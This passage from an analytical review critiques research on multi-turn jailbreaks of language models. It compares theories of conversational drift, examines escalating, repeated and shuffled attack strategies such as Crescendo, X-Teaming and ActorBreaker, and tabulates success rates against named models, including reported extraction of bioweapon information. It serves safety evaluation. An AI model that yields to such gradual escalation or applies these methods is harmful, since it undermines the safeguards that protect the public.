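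The third prediction failed in these toy models once training went far enough. Arora and colleagues suggest that real instruction tuning stops before this point because developers use so little computing power for it compared with pretraining. If they are right, the prediction depends on a training practice that was common in 2024, and it could stop being true as companies train differently.

### Drift that levels off

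When the user applies steady pressure, the theory has the model moving one way or the other, away from the tipping point described in the previous section. Dongre and colleagues argue for a different picture, in which drift settles at a stable level. They write the change in a model's divergence from GPT-4.1 between one turn and the next as

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative (and not below −2), the divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, settling around $-a/b$. They found a negative $b$ in every case they reported. The estimated level is 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, somewhat above the running average of 17.5 mentioned earlier, and 14.8 for the 70B version.

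But a negative $b$ is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back. If the divergence at each turn were an independent draw from one fixed distribution, an unusually high value would tend to be followed by a lower one by chance alone, and the regression would give a $b$ of about −1. The estimates without reminders were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for the 8B model. At −1.05, the divergence in one turn barely predicts the divergence in the next. The writing task also lasted only eight turns, which gives only seven changes between turns.

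Dongre and colleagues tested whether reminding a model of its goal lowers the level. For Llama 3.1 8B the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but for the 70B model it rose from 14.8 to 15.7, contrary to their summary that reminders consistently lowered it. The 8B estimate is also doubtful, because its $b$ with reminders was −2.44, so a deviation from the supposed equilibrium would grow by 44% each turn while switching sign. Reminders did better in a second test, where models played customers of a shop or an airline. Average divergence fell by 6 to 12% for all three models, and another model rated them higher on keeping to their roles.

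In two ordinary tasks, the models' behaviour didn't get steadily further from GPT-4.1's as the conversation continued. This is a good reason to doubt that long chats degrade models by themselves. It is weak evidence about what happens when a user is trying to misalign a model, because no one in these tasks asked for anything the models had learned to avoid.

### Do instructions fade?

People often attribute drift to a chat's length instead of its content. One version of this explanation is that self-attention computes weighted averages whose weights add up to 1, so the operator's instructions at the top have to share a fixed total with an ever longer chat. If every token received the same weight, 100 tokens of instructions would receive half the total in a text of 200 tokens, but only 0.4% in a text of 25,000. The model might then behave badly because its instructions receive so little weight,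 without having inferred anything about who is writing.

Real attention weights are far from equal. They grow exponentially with a score for how well two tokens match, and a score advantage of about 5.5 would again give those 100 tokens half the weight in the longer text. Training can teach a model to give instructions such an advantage, so dilution is a risk but not inevitable.

The two explanations make different predictions about harmless text. A long chat about gardening isn't evidence that its author is rude, so under Wolf and colleagues' theory it shouldn't make rudeness more likely. Under the dilution explanation, it would weaken the instructions as much as an equally long exchange of insults.

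### Tipping without Bayes' rule

Johnson and Huo (2026), two physicists at George Washington University, also start from attention, but in their account the content of the text matters. Their paper, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, uses a simplified model with a single attention operation to derive a formula for predicting when chatbots go out of control. In October, Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reported that the journal *Patterns* was publishing the university team's formula.

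A language model represents pieces of text as vectors (lists of numbers). The dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point in similar directions. Let $A$ be the conversation so far, $B$ typical good output and $D$ typical bad output. The simplified model averages the vectors in the text, giving more weight to those that match the latest one. It then produces $B$ or $D$, whichever has the larger dot product with that average.

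If $A\cdot D$ exceeds $A\cdot B$, the output is bad immediately. Otherwise the model produces $B$, which becomes part of the text and draws the average towards itself. One might expect this to make the model safer, but it does so only if $B\cdot B$ is larger than $B\cdot D$. When $D$ is a longer vector pointing in a similar direction, the opposite can happen, and every good output brings a bad one closer. The switch then comes after $n^*$ good outputs, where

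$$n^* = \frac{A\cdot B - A\cdot D}{B\cdot D - B\cdot B}\;e^{A\cdot B - B\cdot B}$$

rounded up to a whole number. (This leaves out a scale factor in the exponent.)

Johnson and Huo illustrate the idea with $A$ = (0.4, −0.3), $B$ = (0.8, 0) and $D$ = (0.9, 0.5). The first output is good because $A\cdot B$ is 0.32 and $A\cdot D$ is only 0.21. The second is bad because $B\cdot D$ is 0.72 and $B\cdot B$ is only 0.64, so $n^*$ is 1. Earlier text can change the timing. If the conversation contains $A$ twice, the switch comes after two good outputs. Adding two pieces of text that point towards $D$, such as (0.2, 0.2), makes it come after one good output, and adding two that point away from $D$, such as (−0.2, −0.2), makes it come after four.

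In this account, an unbroken series of good replies can itself lead to a bad one, whereas in the Bayesian theory, text typical of a well-behaved author is, on average, evidence against the ill-behaved one. The two accounts also disagree about alignment training. In the Bayesian theory, if the conditions of Theorem 1 hold, training can only delay the shift. Johnson and Huo accept that training could separate $B$ and $D$ so well that the switch never happens for a given topic, although they expect that other topics or hostile prompts could still cause it.

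Their evidence comes mostly from small models without alignment training. They asked six models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether bad output would come immediately or later in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13, only three fewer. A follow-up, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. It compares this result with the 50% expected from coin tosses, which is much easier to beat than always guessing "immediately".

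The procedure also gives the formula an advantage. Before making a prediction, the researchers let the model write the first token of its answer and included that token in the calculation. Most of the answers turned bad immediately, so the first token may already have revealed a good deal about the rest of the answer.

It is also uncertain how much of a full model's behavior the simplified one captures. Johnson and Huo put the same vectors through a complete transformer layer, the repeating unit of a language model, with 50 sets of random weights. Bad output appeared every time, typically at step five instead of step four. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) likewise finds that attention alone can produce the switch in controlled examples, though other parts of the network may change when it happens and what it looks like. Attention is therefore a plausible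 cause of sudden changes, but no one has yet used the formula to predict, from a chatbot's internal activity, the turn at which a user would misalign it.

### Evidence from real conversations

The follow-up also contains the only test in this section on chats that people held for their own reasons. Stanford researchers had collected conversations from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and labelled the messages for signs of trouble. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies in 3,278 conversations from this collection to see what predicted an undesirable reply. They report odds ratios, where 1 means no association.

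| Feature of the conversation so far | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.7 | 3.5 to 6.4 |
| User's previous message was undesirable | 2.7 | 1.7 to 4.2 |
| Length | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

Long conversations weren't noticeably worse once the analysis took their content into account, which counts against fading instructions as the main cause of trouble in these chats. The result for earlier content is what we would expect if evidence accumulates. Unlike the experiments with invented histories, it comes from conversations in which the chatbot wrote its own replies.

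Johnson and Huo see the pattern as support for their formula. They argue that all three rows fit only an account with a "signed direction", in which some content pushes towards bad output and some pushes away from it. The running log-odds also have a signed direction. The analysis used the labels on the messages and nothing from inside the chatbots, so it isn't evidence for attention over Bayes' rule.

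This pattern may not show that earlier content has any effect. Some conversations are about delusions from start to finish, so their early and late replies will both tend to be bad even if neither influences the other. Johnson and Huo reject this explanation because, they argue, it would make the first two odds ratios about equal. But an average over many messages is a better guide to a conversation's subject than any single message, so it could be the stronger predictor even if earlier content has no effect. Bad replies did cluster more than chance would produce, though the correlation between consecutive replies was only 0.09. The study had 19 participants, all of whom had reported harm, so it is hard to know how far the pattern extends to other users.

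The persona measurements of Lu and colleagues seem to conflict with this finding, since the user's latest message predicted the next reply well. Both results can hold if the history works partly by shaping what the user writes next. Neither study shows how much of the effect would remain if the user sent the same message after a different history. Measuring that requires an experiment that keeps the last message fixed and changes only the history, as Geng and colleagues did in their work on stated beliefs.

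## Does the history matter, or only the number of attempts?

Wolf and colleagues attribute a successful conversation to the history's effect on the model. But a user who sends ten messages also gets ten chances at a bad reply, and has read nine replies before writing the last message. Either advantage could make a conversation work better than a single message, even if the history had no effect on the model.

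### Four explanations

Li and colleagues contrast two hypotheses about the model. The accumulation hypothesis is that a long history weakens safety training whatever it contains, much as in the account of fading instructions. The organization hypothesis is that success depends on how the request unfolds from turn to turn.

The other two explanations are about the user. If each attempt has some chance of working, ten turns are more likely to succeed than one because the user gets ten tries. The user may also learn from the replies, including refusals, what the model will accept, and adjust later requests to fit. Three experiments would help distinguish the explanations.

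| Explanation | Fill the history with repeats of the refused request | Shuffle the earlier messages | Send only the last message, in a new chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | No loss | No loss | Success falls |
| Order | Success falls | Success falls | Success falls |
| More tries | No loss, if the tries are independent | No loss | As good as any other single try |
| Learning from replies | Success falls | Little loss | Little loss |

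Several of these may be true at once. The Bayesian theory leaves room for order to matter, but not for volume alone.

### Repeating, escalating and shuffling

Li and colleagues tested four models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They made each request directly, then tried two methods that used up to ten turns. The first method repeated a refused request with slight rewording, and the second started from safe, related topics and worked towards the request. They counted a request as a success if any reply scored at least 4 on a five-point scale of harmfulness.

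On GPT-4o, asking once succeeded 12% of the time, repetition 18% and the gradual approach 71%. On the other three models, repetition raised the success rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points over asking once, while the gradual approach raised it by 39 to 62.

Chance alone could produce a gain of six requests in 100, but not a gain of 59, so the number of turns can't explain the result. The number of words might still contribute, because a refusal is usually shorter than a helpful answer. One history is also full of the model's refusals, while the other contains mostly helpful answers. If each refusal makes the next more likely, as Wolf and colleagues assume, repetition within one chat is a particularly ineffective way to use ten turns, and the gradual approach looks good partly because it is being compared with repetition.

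A second test varied the series of questions the attacker asked before each of 50 harmful requests. The questions were labelled by how harmful they were, and Li and colleagues arranged them from mild to severe, put them in random order, or used only mild ones. On average across seven open models, the attack succeeded 89% of the time when the questions went from mild to severe, 77% when they were all mild and 60% when the order was random.

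The rising order did at least as well as the alternatives on every model, though it tied with mild questions on two models and with random order on a third. On Llama 3 it succeeded 82% of the time, against 46% for mild questions and 48% for random order. On the two Vicuna models, mild questions alone succeeded 96% and 100% of the time, but random order only 24% and 28%, so asking severe questions at the wrong moment seems to make the attack less likely to succeed.

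Order clearly matters in this test, but the 77% for mild questions suggests that much of the effect doesn't depend on escalation. All the models in these two tests date from 2023 and 2024. Each figure in the second test is based on 50 requests, so a difference of a few points means little.

### Ten tries in one chat are not ten independent tries

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang et al., 2025) finds that multi-turn attacks are roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn ones. The small gain that Li and colleagues got from repetition on GPT-4o doesn't necessarily contradict this. They repeated the request inside one chat, so each new attempt followed the earlier refusals, whereas resampling starts each attempt from an empty history.

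How much could independent attempts achieve? In the notation of *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), $\theta_i$ is the probability that one attempt at request $i$ succeeds, and ASR@$N$ is the attack success rate when the attacker has $N$ attempts at each of $K$ requests. If the attempts are independent, the expected rate is

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\right]$$

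Suppose the average θ is 12%, as for GPT-4o, and the attacker tries each request ten times. The success rate rises to 72% if every request has a 12% chance on each try, but stays at 12% if 12 requests in 100 always succeed and the others never do. For a given average, the success rate is highest when all requests have the same chance, so 72% is a ceiling. The next table compares this ceiling with the results of Li and colleagues.

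| Model | Asked once | Repeated in one chat | Gradual approach | Ceiling for ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

The gradual approach came within four points of the ceiling on three of the four models and fell well short of it on DeepSeek-V3. The ceiling for Llama 3.3 70B is uncertain because it rests on five successes. The test therefore doesn't rule out that ten new chats would have done as well as one gradual conversation. The two papers needn't conflict, since Li and colleagues show that a gradual approach beats repetition within a chat, while Yang and colleagues compare conversations with attempts that don't share a history.

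By the same formula, an average success rate of 65% per attempt could have been enough for Crescendo's 69 successes out of 70, given four independent attempts at each task.

The success rate over repeated attempts is often well below the ceiling. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran scripted conversations from several collections up to ten times each. With one older collection, success on GPT-4.1-mini rose only from 55% to 66% over ten tries, although it would have passed 99% if every conversation had the same chance of working on each try. With another, success on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 7% to 34%, against a ceiling of 52%. Extra tries help much more in some cases than in others because some conversations work almost every time and others almost never. For GPT-4o in the table above, the chance of at least one success in ten new chats could have been anywhere between 12% and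 72%.

Published comparisons often don't control for the number of attempts. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests under the same limits on turns, retries, model calls and strategies sampled. These limits changed the ranking, and some methods lost much of their advantage. Sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could also rival more elaborate ways of generating varied strategies. A high success rate may therefore partly reflect how much searching the attacker was allowed to do.

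Li and colleagues found something similar when they tested the components of ActorAttack, which approaches a request along several parallel paths. Adding paths raised success with diminishing returns, as the formula predicts, because the requests that remain after a few tries are the ones with low θ. Removing the chain of steps that prepares the request within each path reduced success substantially, and Li and colleagues consider this chain the more important component.

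The answer also depends on the model. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested single-turn and multi-turn methods on three collections of harmful requests. On Qwen2.5 7B, the single-turn method AutoDAN-Turbo had an average success rate of 71%, compared with 56% for Crescendo and 37% for ActorAttack, which are both multi-turn. On gpt-oss-20b, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged only 4% and Crescendo 8%, but ActorAttack averaged 35%. These methods differ in many ways besides the number of turns. Still, a model that resists single messages well can be much weaker against some conversations, which is hard to explain if conversations are only repeated single-turn attacks.

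### Taking messages out

He et al. took finished jailbreak conversations, removed one earlier exchange at a time, and had the model answer the same final message again. In conversations where the jailbreak had succeeded, 47.1% of these removals turned the harmful reply into a safe one.

Nearly half the removals seemed to matter, which suggests that the history has some effect. But the figure probably overstates that effect, because each new reply is a fresh random draw. If a final message works 70% of the time with the full history, 30% of the removals would seem to matter even if the missing exchange had no effect. Correcting for this would require drawing new replies with nothing removed and subtracting their failure rate.

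There is also an error in the other direction, because two exchanges may have the same effect. Removing either one would then change nothing, but removing both would stop the attack. The 52.9% therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could drop half the conversation at once.

In failed conversations, removing an exchange led to a harmful reply only 5.9% of the time. This suggests that a single refusal was rarely the only thing preventing the attack from succeeding, though several together might have been. Attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. Either the early refusal made gpt-oss-20b more resistant, or the requests it refused early were ones it would have refused anyway.

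Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed whole stretches from the beginning instead of single exchanges. Take an attack with user messages $q_1, \ldots, q_j$ that reached a score $v_j$ on a scale of harmfulness. Send only the last $k$ messages in a new chat, unchanged, let the model write new replies, and call the resulting score $\tilde v_{j,k}$. The effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that recovers the original score, within a tolerance ε:

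$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde v_{j,k} \ge v_j - \varepsilon\}$$

If an attack took five messages but the last two would have worked alone, the effective horizon is 2 and its ratio to the full length is 0.4.

Wei and colleagues measured this ratio for two automated attacks. X-Teaming uses several language models to plan and write the messages, while TROJail uses one model that has learned to attack through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. For successful attacks of three or more messages, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6 with both. In a larger test of X-Teaming, 111 successful five-message attacks had an average ratio of 0.51, meaning that about half the messages were enough to repeat the success.

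Wei and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the earlier messages useless. The attacker may have needed the replies to them to find the later ones. Once it has found a message that works, it can discard the conversation that led to it. We would expect this if attackers learn from replies.

Luck also shortens the measured horizon, because each replay is a new random draw and the horizon is defined by the shortest one that works. If the history had no effect and replays of every length succeeded 20% of the time, the average ratio for five-message attacks reproduced by at least one replay would be 0.51, the same as the measured value. A ratio near a half therefore can't show that the model needed the remaining messages. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates.

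A further experiment counts more directly against volume. Wei and colleagues gave attacks that had failed after five turns up to five more. When X-Teaming continued from the whole failed conversation, its success rate rose by 8.8 points on average over six models. Going back to the most promising turn and keeping everything before it raised the rate by 10.5 points. Starting from the same turn, but with only as much history as was needed to reproduce its score, raised it by 17.4. If volume helped the attacker, cutting the history should have hurt. (Part of the gain may come from extra tries, because the attacker has to run replays to find out how much to cut.)

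### Putting the conversation into one message

If the user's words matter more than the exchange, a single message containing all of them should work about as well as the whole conversation. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model. They dropped the model's replies, combined the user's messages into one prompt, and tried three layouts of that prompt on four models from 2024.

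Putting the conversation into a single prompt changed the success rate by between −7.8 and +14.3 points. The rate rose in six of the 12 combinations of model and layout and fell in the other six, with an average gain of 1.8 points. The paper's headline gain of 17.5 points counts the best of the three layouts for each conversation, so the single prompt gets three tries and the conversation gets one. In ten of the 12 combinations, the original conversations produced a larger share of replies with the highest possible harmfulness score.

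On average, then, the attack was almost as effective when the model could not reply between messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar result when they pasted whole conversations into one message, although they kept the replies. Neither result shows that the history is irrelevant, because the earlier messages are still in the prompt. The results fit Theorem 1, which treats text as the same kind of evidence whether the user sends it all at once or in pieces. However, people had originally found the messages by talking to a model and reading its answers.

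An attacker without a message cap may have little to gain from a conversation once the right words are known. But the combined prompts averaged 1,096 tokens, far more than a cap of a few dozen words allows, so a conversation may be the only way for a user under such a cap to get those words into the model's context.

### What the attacker learns

Li and colleagues also compared versions of X-Teaming that differed in how much they could adapt, all with seven turns and the same number of retries. The least flexible followed one fixed plan. The most flexible used a language model that read the whole conversation before deciding how to continue. Between these two, the success rate rose from 54% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 27% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash, with similar gains on two other models. So an attacker that reads the replies does better with the same number of turns, though some of the gain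 may come from variety, because the flexible versions could also choose among several plans.

An attacker can also learn before the conversation starts. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to persuade other models over up to five turns. Against four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, its success rate averaged 87.3%, slightly higher than any of the ten methods it was compared with. It succeeded on its first message 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the target model, and roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of its successes came then, before there was any history.

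Feng and colleagues' training reward divided the success score by the turn number, so earlier successes scored higher. They still expected attacks to take more than one turn, because an aligned model would refuse an unprepared first request. The trained attacker apparently found first messages that the models didn't refuse. When they removed the preference for speed, success on one model fell from 93.0% to 90.4% and came later. The early successes show that a trained attacker often doesn't need a history, but they don't show what it could do with one if its training rewarded patience.

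In these attacks, the chance of success on each turn mostly fell as the conversation went on. If accumulated context were the main cause of success, that chance should have kept rising. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker succeeded on the first turn in 67% of conversations. Among conversations where the attacker had not yet succeeded, the success rate was 34% on the second turn and 7% on the third. The chance per turn also fell steadily on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On Mistral 7B it rose from 63% on the first turn to 76% on the second, then fell to 28% on the third. The chance could fall even if context were the main cause, because the easy requests succeed early and leave the harder ones for later turns.

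Song and colleagues present evidence for the opposite view. They compared conversations of two to six turns with single prompts for the same harmful aims, and found that the conversations' advantage grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single prompts succeeded least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points. The attacker's messages were scripted, so the attacker couldn't have learned from the replies during the test.

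The comparison also favours conversations because Song and colleagues included only those that had already worked on several models. The single prompts came from a different generator and, as far as the paper describes, didn't have to pass the same test. Selecting the categories where single prompts did worst exaggerates the gain further, because some of those low scores will have been due to chance. A shift in the model would produce a growing gap like this one, but selection could explain an unknown part of it.

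### How much is shift and how much is search?

Three success rates would separate what the history does to the model from what the attacker gains by searching. Let $a$ be the rate for the original request in a new chat, $b$ the rate for the attacker's last message in a new chat, and $c$ the rate for that same message after its history. Then

$$c - a = (b - a) + (c - b)$$

The first difference on the right is the gain from finding a better message, and the second is the gain from the history. If $a$ were 10%, $b$ 40% and $c$ 70%, each gain would be 30 percentage points.

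The two-message attacks of Wei and colleagues allow a rough estimate, because their ratio is 0.5 if the last message is enough and 1 if it isn't. X-Teaming's average of 0.73 therefore means that the last message alone reproduced about 54% of the successes. TROJail's average of 0.68 means that it reproduced 64%. The X-Teaming attacks were on Llama 3.3 70B, where direct requests had succeeded only 5% of the time in the tests of Li and colleagues. Together, these figures imply that about half of the success in these short attacks comes from finding a better message and somewhat less than half from the history.

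This split could be off in either direction, since the two studies used different requests and different thresholds for success. The history's share may be too high because some full conversations would also fail if repeated. It would be too low if the average left out attacks that no replay could reproduce, which have no effective horizon. Longer conversations may depend more on their history, but the lucky replays described above make the figures for them hard to interpret.

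Not all of the history's effect is the kind of shift that Wolf and colleagues describe. A last message such as "make that one ruder" fails in a new chat because "that one" refers to nothing there. In this case, the history gives the message its meaning without changing the model's disposition. The history may also make a bad reply more likely from the well-behaved component, as in the lesson on Shakespeare's insults. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by removing messages.

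Search probably accounts for less of the effect when every message must be short. The attacks in the estimate above had no length cap, so the attacker could put the framing, background and request all in the last message. A user limited to a few dozen words per message has fewer single messages to choose from and must put more of this material in earlier turns. Measuring how much search and history each contribute for such a user would require running the original request, the last message alone and the full conversation equally often, all under the same cap.

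## How often does this succeed against current models?

Human testers supplied much of the early evidence. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues collected the 537 human jailbreaks that Ha and colleagues later turned into single prompts. The collection contains only successes, so we can't use it to estimate how often such attempts fail.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compares attacks sent as one prompt with the same attacks spread over several turns. The single prompts worked 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%. These averages are similar, but results differed widely between models. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single prompts. On GPT-3.5, no attack worked only as a conversation. Both models are now several generations old.

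### Rates from October 2026

Wei and colleagues tested newer models while studying how much conversation history an attack needs. They ran two automated attacks, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. ActorBreaker builds each conversation around something related to the request. A language model wrote the attacker's messages, and each attack had up to five turns. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success. Attacks that failed then got up to five more turns. The table gives the results for the most effective way of continuing, the restart with a shortened history described in the previous section.

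| Model | X-Teaming, five turns | With up to five more | ActorBreaker, five turns | With up to five more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 33.9% | 8.2% | 24.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 25.8% | 13.2% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 42.8% | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 63.5% | 26.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 90.5% | 37.1% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 95.6% | 32.7% | 60.4% |

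The choice of attack makes a large difference. Llama 3.3 70B looks far weaker than Gemini 3.8 Flash under X-Teaming but only slightly weaker under ActorBreaker. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the extra turns matter just as much as the choice of attack. Its 13.8% success rate represents 22 of 159 requests, with a 95% margin of error of about five points either way, and the extra turns raised the number of successes to 54.

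GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the lowest rates after five turns, complied with a third of the requests when X-Teaming could use up to ten turns. Muse-Glimmer-30B had the lowest rate against X-Teaming at that limit, but still complied with a quarter. OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations of models, whose rates may differ.

### Cisco's tests

The networking company Cisco has run two larger comparisons. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. Single messages succeeded 13.1% of the time on average and multi-turn attacks 64.2%. The multi-turn rate ranged from 25.9% for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.8% for Mistral Large 2. (Chang and colleagues describe multi-turn attacks as two to ten times as successful as single messages, but their own figures give 1.7 to 8.5 times.)

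The paper suggests that Gemma's multi-turn rate was low because Google emphasises safety. But single-message attacks succeeded against Gemma 15.3% of the time, an above-average rate that would be odd for an unusually safe model. Gemma also has only a billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama model in the test. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation, or give answers too poor to count as harmful, so its low multi-turn rate could be partly due to a lack of ability.

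In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) repeated the comparison in May on 15 closed models, which users can reach only through the companies' interfaces. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and, on average, 466 multi-turn attacks.

| Model | Single messages | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
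| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Multi-turn jailbreaks succeeded half as often against Grok when the model reasoned before replying. GPT-5.4 was easier to jailbreak over several turns than its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, where the attacks succeeded about 12% of the time.

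Amazon's models resisted conversations better than single messages. Extra turns may still help the attacker, because the two columns differ in more than the number of turns. Many of the single messages used a template, such as impersonation, instead of a plain request, and Cisco's team had deliberately included messages with high success rates. Strong single messages can easily succeed more often than mediocre conversations.

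The success rate depended much more on the model than on the type of conversation. Across all 15 models, role-play had the highest average success rate, 29.9%, and Crescendo the lowest, 20.0%. Within each type, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

Conley and Chang count successes per attack, and their conversations contained 4.8 attacks on average. If Claude Opus 4.5's conversations were typical, its 11.2% success rate could mean that between 11% of them (if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together) and 54% (if no conversation contained more than one success) contained a success. Attacks in the same conversation are also unlikely to be independent, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret. With 466 independent attacks, a rate of 12% would have a margin of error of about three percentage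 points. If only the roughly 97 conversations per model were independent, the margin would be over six points. Six of the models scored between 11% and 14%, which is too close to rank them from these data.

In July, Cisco researchers reported getting information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). The article's headline gives success rates of up to 88%, which matches the May study's result for Grok without reasoning. That study covered many kinds of request, so the figure shouldn't be read as the success rate for questions about biological weapons. The July test shows that such attacks can work on all three chatbots, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

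### Why does one model have several rates?

Several of these studies tested Llama 3.3 70B with the same weights. In tests by Wei and colleagues, ActorBreaker succeeded against it 33% of the time and X-Teaming 81%. The gradual approach of Li and colleagues, described in the previous section, succeeded 44% of the time, and the attacks in Cisco's tests succeeded 87% of the time.

Success rates also vary among closed models. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models with Crescendo, X-Teaming and CrescendoX, which combines Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying them. Four of the models also appear in Cisco's May study.

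| Model | Cisco | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 43.5% | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.4% | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |

In every column, both Claude models resist better than Grok and Gemini. A broad ranking like this seems fairly reliable, but the percentages and the order of Grok and Gemini are not. A developer who tested Claude Haiku 4.5 only with X-Teaming would have found one success in 159 requests and might have concluded that conversations were no threat.

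The attacker's budget explains some of the variation. Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks with up to 50 exchanges per request. They then limited the attacks to ten exchanges per request, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Against GPT-5, the smaller budget cut the success rate of Chain of Attack, which often backtracks to an earlier turn, from 81.1% to 45.9%. X-Teaming's rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo's stayed at about 24%, so it compares much better with the others when the budget is small.

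A test that allows only a few turns can miss a weakness entirely. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), a set of multi-turn safety tests, models' safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply. A three-turn test would have missed most of the fall. The authors attribute the fall to context that builds up until the model crosses a threshold, much as Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts. But scores would also fall at that point without any build-up if the harmful request tends to come late in the dialogue.

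Success rates also depend on the topics tested. In Cisco's May study, attacks about murder succeeded 61.3% of the time across the 15 models, and those about bomb threats 3.7%, so a tester could greatly change a model's average by choosing different topics. Conley and Chang warn that their rates are for a deliberately difficult set of prompts and aren't estimates of how often real users cause harm.

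A model's name also doesn't fully identify what was tested. Conley and Chang tested models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may have. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results for closed models may reflect safeguards that companies run alongside the model. An attack that succeeds against a model can still fail against the product if a filter stops the harmful reply.

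### What counts as a success?

Someone also has to decide whether a reply is harmful enough to count as a success. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a language model to score their automated Crescendo attacks, and found that its scores didn't always match their definition of a successful jailbreak. They therefore manually carried out the five attacks whose internal effects they studied, to make sure each one met their criteria.

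Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters by having three automated judges score the same outputs. Two gave yes-or-no verdicts and one used a five-point scale. For each attack on GPT-4o, the table compares the success rate according to the attack's own judge with the share of requests for which all three judges recorded a success. Both columns use the larger budget.

| Attack | Its own judge | All three judges |
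|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% |

Foot-in-the-Door starts with a harmless version of the request and escalates in small steps. Its success rate is 13 points higher than Crescendo's when scored by its own judge, but 47 points lower when all three judges must agree that an attack succeeded. The judges adapted from Foot-in-the-Door and Chain of Attack were usually about equally lenient, but on Foot-in-the-Door's outputs, the Chain of Attack judge counted fewer than half as many successes as the Foot-in-the-Door judge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack may inflate that attack's results.

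Requiring all three judges to agree doesn't give the true rate, because adding judges can only lower the count. If each judge independently missed 10% of real successes, together they would miss 27%. The stricter count may also understate how well some attacks work, because an attack usually stops once its own judge reports success. With a lenient judge, it may stop at a mildly harmful reply when another turn would have produced one that satisfied all three. The 17.6% for Foot-in-the-Door therefore measures what it had obtained when it stopped, and it might have obtained more with a stricter judge guiding it.

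Some of the disagreement over whether an attack succeeded comes from cases that reasonable people could judge differently. A model may refuse the final request after giving away useful parts of the answer in earlier turns, or it may supply half of what the attacker wanted.

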